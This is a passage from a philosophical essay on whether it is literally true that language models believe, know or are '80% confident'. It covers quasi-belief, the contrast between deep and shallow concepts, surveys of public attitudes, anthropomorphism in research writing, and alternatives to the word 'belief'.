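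The idea of make-believe fits companion apps better. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts 2024) describes an elaborate pretence in which users give an artificial agent a life of its own and imagine what it does when they aren't looking. The idea stops fitting when users forget that they are pretending, and *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (Friend and Goffin) discusses the fear that people will respond to empathetic chatbots as if they were real people and become dependent on them.

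### Quasi-belief

Chalmers describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. We could say that a model has a quasi-credence of 0.8 if we can interpret its behaviour that way, and leave open whether it also has a real credence. People who disagree about what belief is can then discuss the same experiment. Chalmers is proposing a new way to talk. His proposal would be wrong as an account of what people already mean, since few users who say "ChatGPT thinks so" have a technical term in mind.

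Congdon objects that ELIZA would qualify too, since we could say that it quasi-desires to know more about the person typing. But the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel to Congdon like a matter of degree. Congdon also thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one.

The seriousness of the ELIZA problem depends on how well the interpretation has to predict behavior. If we suppose that ELIZA wants to know about our family, we will soon be puzzled by how little it uses what we tell it. A modern chatbot can use the same information many messages later. But a definition of quasi-belief that excludes ELIZA needs a threshold for predictive success, and Goldstein and Lederman's definition of belief faced the same difficulty.

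### Submarines and aeroplanes

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking if computers can think was as uninteresting as asking if submarines can swim. A submarine moves through water, but English speakers reserve "swim" for certain ways of doing so. They use "fly" more broadly, so an aeroplane literally flies even though it doesn't flap its wings.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin uses this contrast to separate two kinds of mental concept. Whether a deep concept like "swim" applies to something depends a good deal on how it works inside, while whether a shallow concept like "fly" applies depends mostly on what it does. Shevlin's example of a fairly deep concept is mental imagery. Some people report having no mental images but can still tell whether one shape is a rotated version of another. We say they do this without imagery, rather than with a different kind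 of imagery. Nausea also seems deep, because it involves particular bodily processes. Shevlin thinks belief is relatively shallow. If so, "the model is 80% confident" could be literally true of a network that works nothing like a brain.

Shevlin's reason is that we usually ascribe beliefs because of stable patterns in behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say she believes eating meat is wrong, without knowing anything about her neurons. This shows how we find out what people believe, but it does not prove that the concept is shallow. For thousands of years people recognised water by how it looked and tasted, but many philosophers think a liquid with a different chemical composition would not have been water, even if nobody at the time could have told the difference. Fodor, who required beliefs to have a particular inner structure, could say the same about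 belief.

Dijkstra would presumably have seen this as a dispute about English. Shevlin largely agrees, but thinks the ordinary words still matter. Someone who asks whether their AI companion understands them may not be satisfied with a technical report on how it works.

Shevlin also suggests that states can be more or less like beliefs in several ways, such as how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs and how much emotion they carry. Human beliefs already vary in these ways. A religious conviction may be part of someone's identity, while a belief about where they left their glasses is easily given up. A model's states could then count as beliefs to some degree, which fits Shanahan's view that the word needs fewer caveats as systems become more capable.

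How much a model's state resembles a belief doesn't depend on how confident the model is. A model might assign 99% probability to a claim it can use only to complete one sentence, and 55% to another claim that it uses in planning, revises when given new evidence, and applies to unfamiliar problems.

The graded view makes an overall verdict hard. An agent might respond to evidence better than most people do but retain nothing the next day, and we have no formula for weighing one against the other. The view also puts a chess computer somewhere on the scale. Shevlin answers that a chess computer's states are confined to one game, so grouping them with ours would explain little, whereas a language model has belief-like states on almost every subject people write about. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but we still have to decide where literal belief begins. We have the same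 problem with "tall", and we can still truly say that some people are tall.

### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever see no need for a reduced or graded sense of "belief". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT is a cognitive agent "on par with humans" and can know, believe, desire and wonder.

One argument for the literal reading starts with what looks like a plain observation. When we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. The argument then links mental capacities to one another, so that answering a question involves, roughly, understanding it, taking something to be the answer and aiming to give it. If the observation is right and the links hold, ChatGPT has a whole network of mental states.

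They also warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind. Aliens with perfect memories and little social sense might conclude that we have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. Young children, too, make things up and give irrelevant answers, and we don't doubt that they have beliefs.

A sceptic would reject the argument's first step, accepting that suitable words appeared on the screen but not that ChatGPT understood anything. The links between capacities can also support the opposite conclusion. If belief requires a goal, and ChatGPT has no goals, then it has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever reverse arguments of this form and argue that since ChatGPT has beliefs, it must have goals too. Neither side can win without independent evidence about goals or beliefs, so the dispute depends on the kind of experiments that the observation was supposed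 to make unnecessary.

One reason to give more weight to our impression that a modern chatbot is a speaker is that it lasts as we use the chatbot, whereas the same impression of ELIZA soon disappears. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that chatbots can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a lasting impression may still be mistaken. A better imitation of a speaker would also sustain the impression for longer. These objections are right, but an impression that survives many attempts to upset it is still better evidence than one that does not.

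### "Knows" and "believes"

People who would hesitate to say that a chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France may still say that it knows this, which is odd if knowledge is a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers the argument that models have beliefs because they know many facts and knowledge is true, well-supported belief. The paper rejects this argument as too simple, because whether models have beliefs depends on whether their internal states meet the requirements for being beliefs.

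"Know" may also have two senses in the argument. When we say that a phone knows its owner's fingerprint, we mean that it stores the information and can use it, not that it has a belief about the fingerprint. If "the model knows the capital of France" means something similar, it doesn't imply belief either.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, offer the term "instrumental knowledge" for such a sense. They grant this knowledge to language models and define it by abilities, including abilities to use language and perform tasks. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have, and leave open how far instrumental knowledge involves a model of the world. The term is useful because we can test for abilities directly. But it tells us less about the contrast with people, since a person's knowledge of geography also shows in what they can do.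 To separate the two kinds, we have to look at what produces the abilities.

Unlike "believe", "know" also commits the speaker to the fact. If Alice says that BOT knows Burundi is south of Rwanda, she is also saying that it is. She can't say that BOT knows Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it isn't. To describe that mistake she needs "thinks" or "believes", and to describe uncertainty she needs something like "80% confident". These words attribute to the system a view that may differ from the speaker's and from the facts, which is perhaps why they sound like a larger claim. We also need them most when explaining errors, as with the coding agent that expected its first change to work.

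### "Bob and BOT both know it"

Linguists test whether a word has two meanings by applying it to two things at once. "The exam was hard, and so was the chair" sounds like a pun because "hard" means difficult when applied to the exam and firm when applied to the chair.

"Bob and BOT both know that Burundi is south of Rwanda" does not sound like a pun, and neither does "The forecaster and the model are both 80% confident of rain". "My grandmother and my laptop both have an excellent memory" does, because "memory" has acquired a separate technical sense for computers. "Bob and my watch both think it is Tuesday" also sounds like a joke. The first example suggests that "know" has not yet acquired a separate meaning for machines, which counts against the claim that ordinary speakers already use it in a special sense.

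The test can't show that BOT knows anything. A child who says "Grandpa and Father Christmas both know I've been good" is using "know" in one sense, but she is wrong about Father Christmas. The test also can't rule out make-believe, since "Ana and the doll both want more tea" is a fine thing to say at a dolls' tea party.

The test also can't show that the two cases work the same way. "The eagle and the airliner flew over the lake" is not a pun, although eagles and airliners stay up in different ways. And the test sometimes misses a difference in meaning. "Lunch was delicious but took for ever" sounds fine, although "lunch" means the food in the first half and the occasion in the second.

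### How people actually talk

Shevlin reports two surveys that asked the public about chatbots' minds. In one, from 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming described consciousness to participants and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two thirds gave an answer above zero, but that would include anyone who answered as low as 1%. In the other, by Global Dialogues, roughly a third of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious or sentient. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical and southern Europeans more open. Adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, seemed to persuade people more than expressions of sympathy did.

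Both surveys were about consciousness, so we can't infer from them how many people think chatbots have beliefs. That number could be larger. Shevlin cites a study in which people readily attributed intentions to corporations but denied that corporations could feel pain. Many people might likewise say that a chatbot believes something without supposing that it feels anything.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers write about models as if they were human. They took sentences about a system, network or model, hid the word for it, and used a small language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". For example, a sentence counted as human-like if "he" and "she" together had a probability of 0.3 and "it" had 0.1. Among abstracts on language models, the share with at least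 one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. In an archive of research on language processing, the share was 5% in 2007 and 11% in 2022. Rates were highest in papers on ethics, dialogue and interpreting models, and among the lowest in papers on syntax.

This method detects sentences that treat a system like a person, whatever verb they use. It might count "The model writes a poem", even though that sentence isn't about belief. The method also doesn't show whether the author would stand by the wording if asked, which is the difference between a sincere ascription and an ironic one. Freire and colleagues suggest that grammar may encourage sincere ascriptions. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as an agent. But the effect can't be very strong, because we also say that a sign says "No parking" without imagining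 that the sign is speaking.

Product design may matter more. Shevlin notes that readers of a novel can easily keep their distance from its characters, whereas companion apps use first-person pronouns and emotional language to reduce that distance. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) adds that chatbots borrow the layout of messaging apps, with turn-taking and pauses for "thinking", and that users often come to take the comparison with a person literally. Someone who starts out saying "the model believes" ironically can therefore come to mean it sincerely without any new evidence about the system.

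### Should researchers find other words?

Ibrahim and Cheng think that human-like concepts harm research even when nobody takes them literally, because they influence what researchers try. For example, people reason in words, so developers had models reason in words, although a network can pass its internal states from one step to the next without turning them into text. If we describe a model as sycophantic, we may try to fix this with prompts about independence and self-assertion, as though the model lacked courage. We could add confidence to their examples. A researcher who thinks of confidence as a human state may ask a model how sure it is and forget about the temperature setting, which people don't have.

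Ibrahim and Cheng credit such concepts with real advances, including step-by-step reasoning, and want researchers to consider other approaches alongside them. This is reasonable, but their examples mostly concern assumptions about how to build and test models. A researcher could drop all those assumptions and still need a word for what a model's answers and decisions have in common.

Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post on a statistics blog, shows how hard it is to replace the word "belief". A speaker who studies models' medical decisions mentions their "beliefs", and the audience objects. The alternatives raise objections too, because "subjective distributions" implies a subject, "risk representations" suggests that models feel things, "pseudo-probability vectors" still needs a verb, and "internal states" assumes an inside. The speaker has barely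 begun to report a finding when the audience interrupts again and the moderator ends the talk. In the comments, Jessica notes that nobody objects when theorists ascribe beliefs to idealised rational agents, and concludes that the choice of words for language models is "messy either way".

Some readers replied that the audience had a point. One argued that the substitutes have only technical faults, whereas "belief" invites people to think of a model as a person. Another thought a paper need only state at the start that its terms come from the study of human behaviour and don't mean quite the same here. That would work for specialists who read the whole paper, but it wouldn't help much when a newspaper quotes one sentence.

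New vocabulary has so far mostly described the people and products involved, rather than the models' states. Freire and colleagues propose "linguistic pareidolia" for our tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, as we see faces in clouds, and "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals people have set. Both terms are useful, but neither helps us describe what has happened when a model expects a test to pass and it fails. In place of new terms, So and colleagues propose changes to the interface, such as animations that show how a model generates its reply while the user waits.

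A more modest remedy for the sentence about *Fight Club* is for researchers to report what they measured. "The model gave a probability of 80% when asked", "it answered 'Fincher' in 80 of 100 samples" and "it gave 'True' a probability of 0.8" are different claims, and any of them could be true without the others. Researchers can keep "80% confident" for cases in which several such measures roughly agree and the figure also predicts what the model will do. Someone who thinks confidence requires consciousness will still object to the word, but will know what the researcher is claiming.
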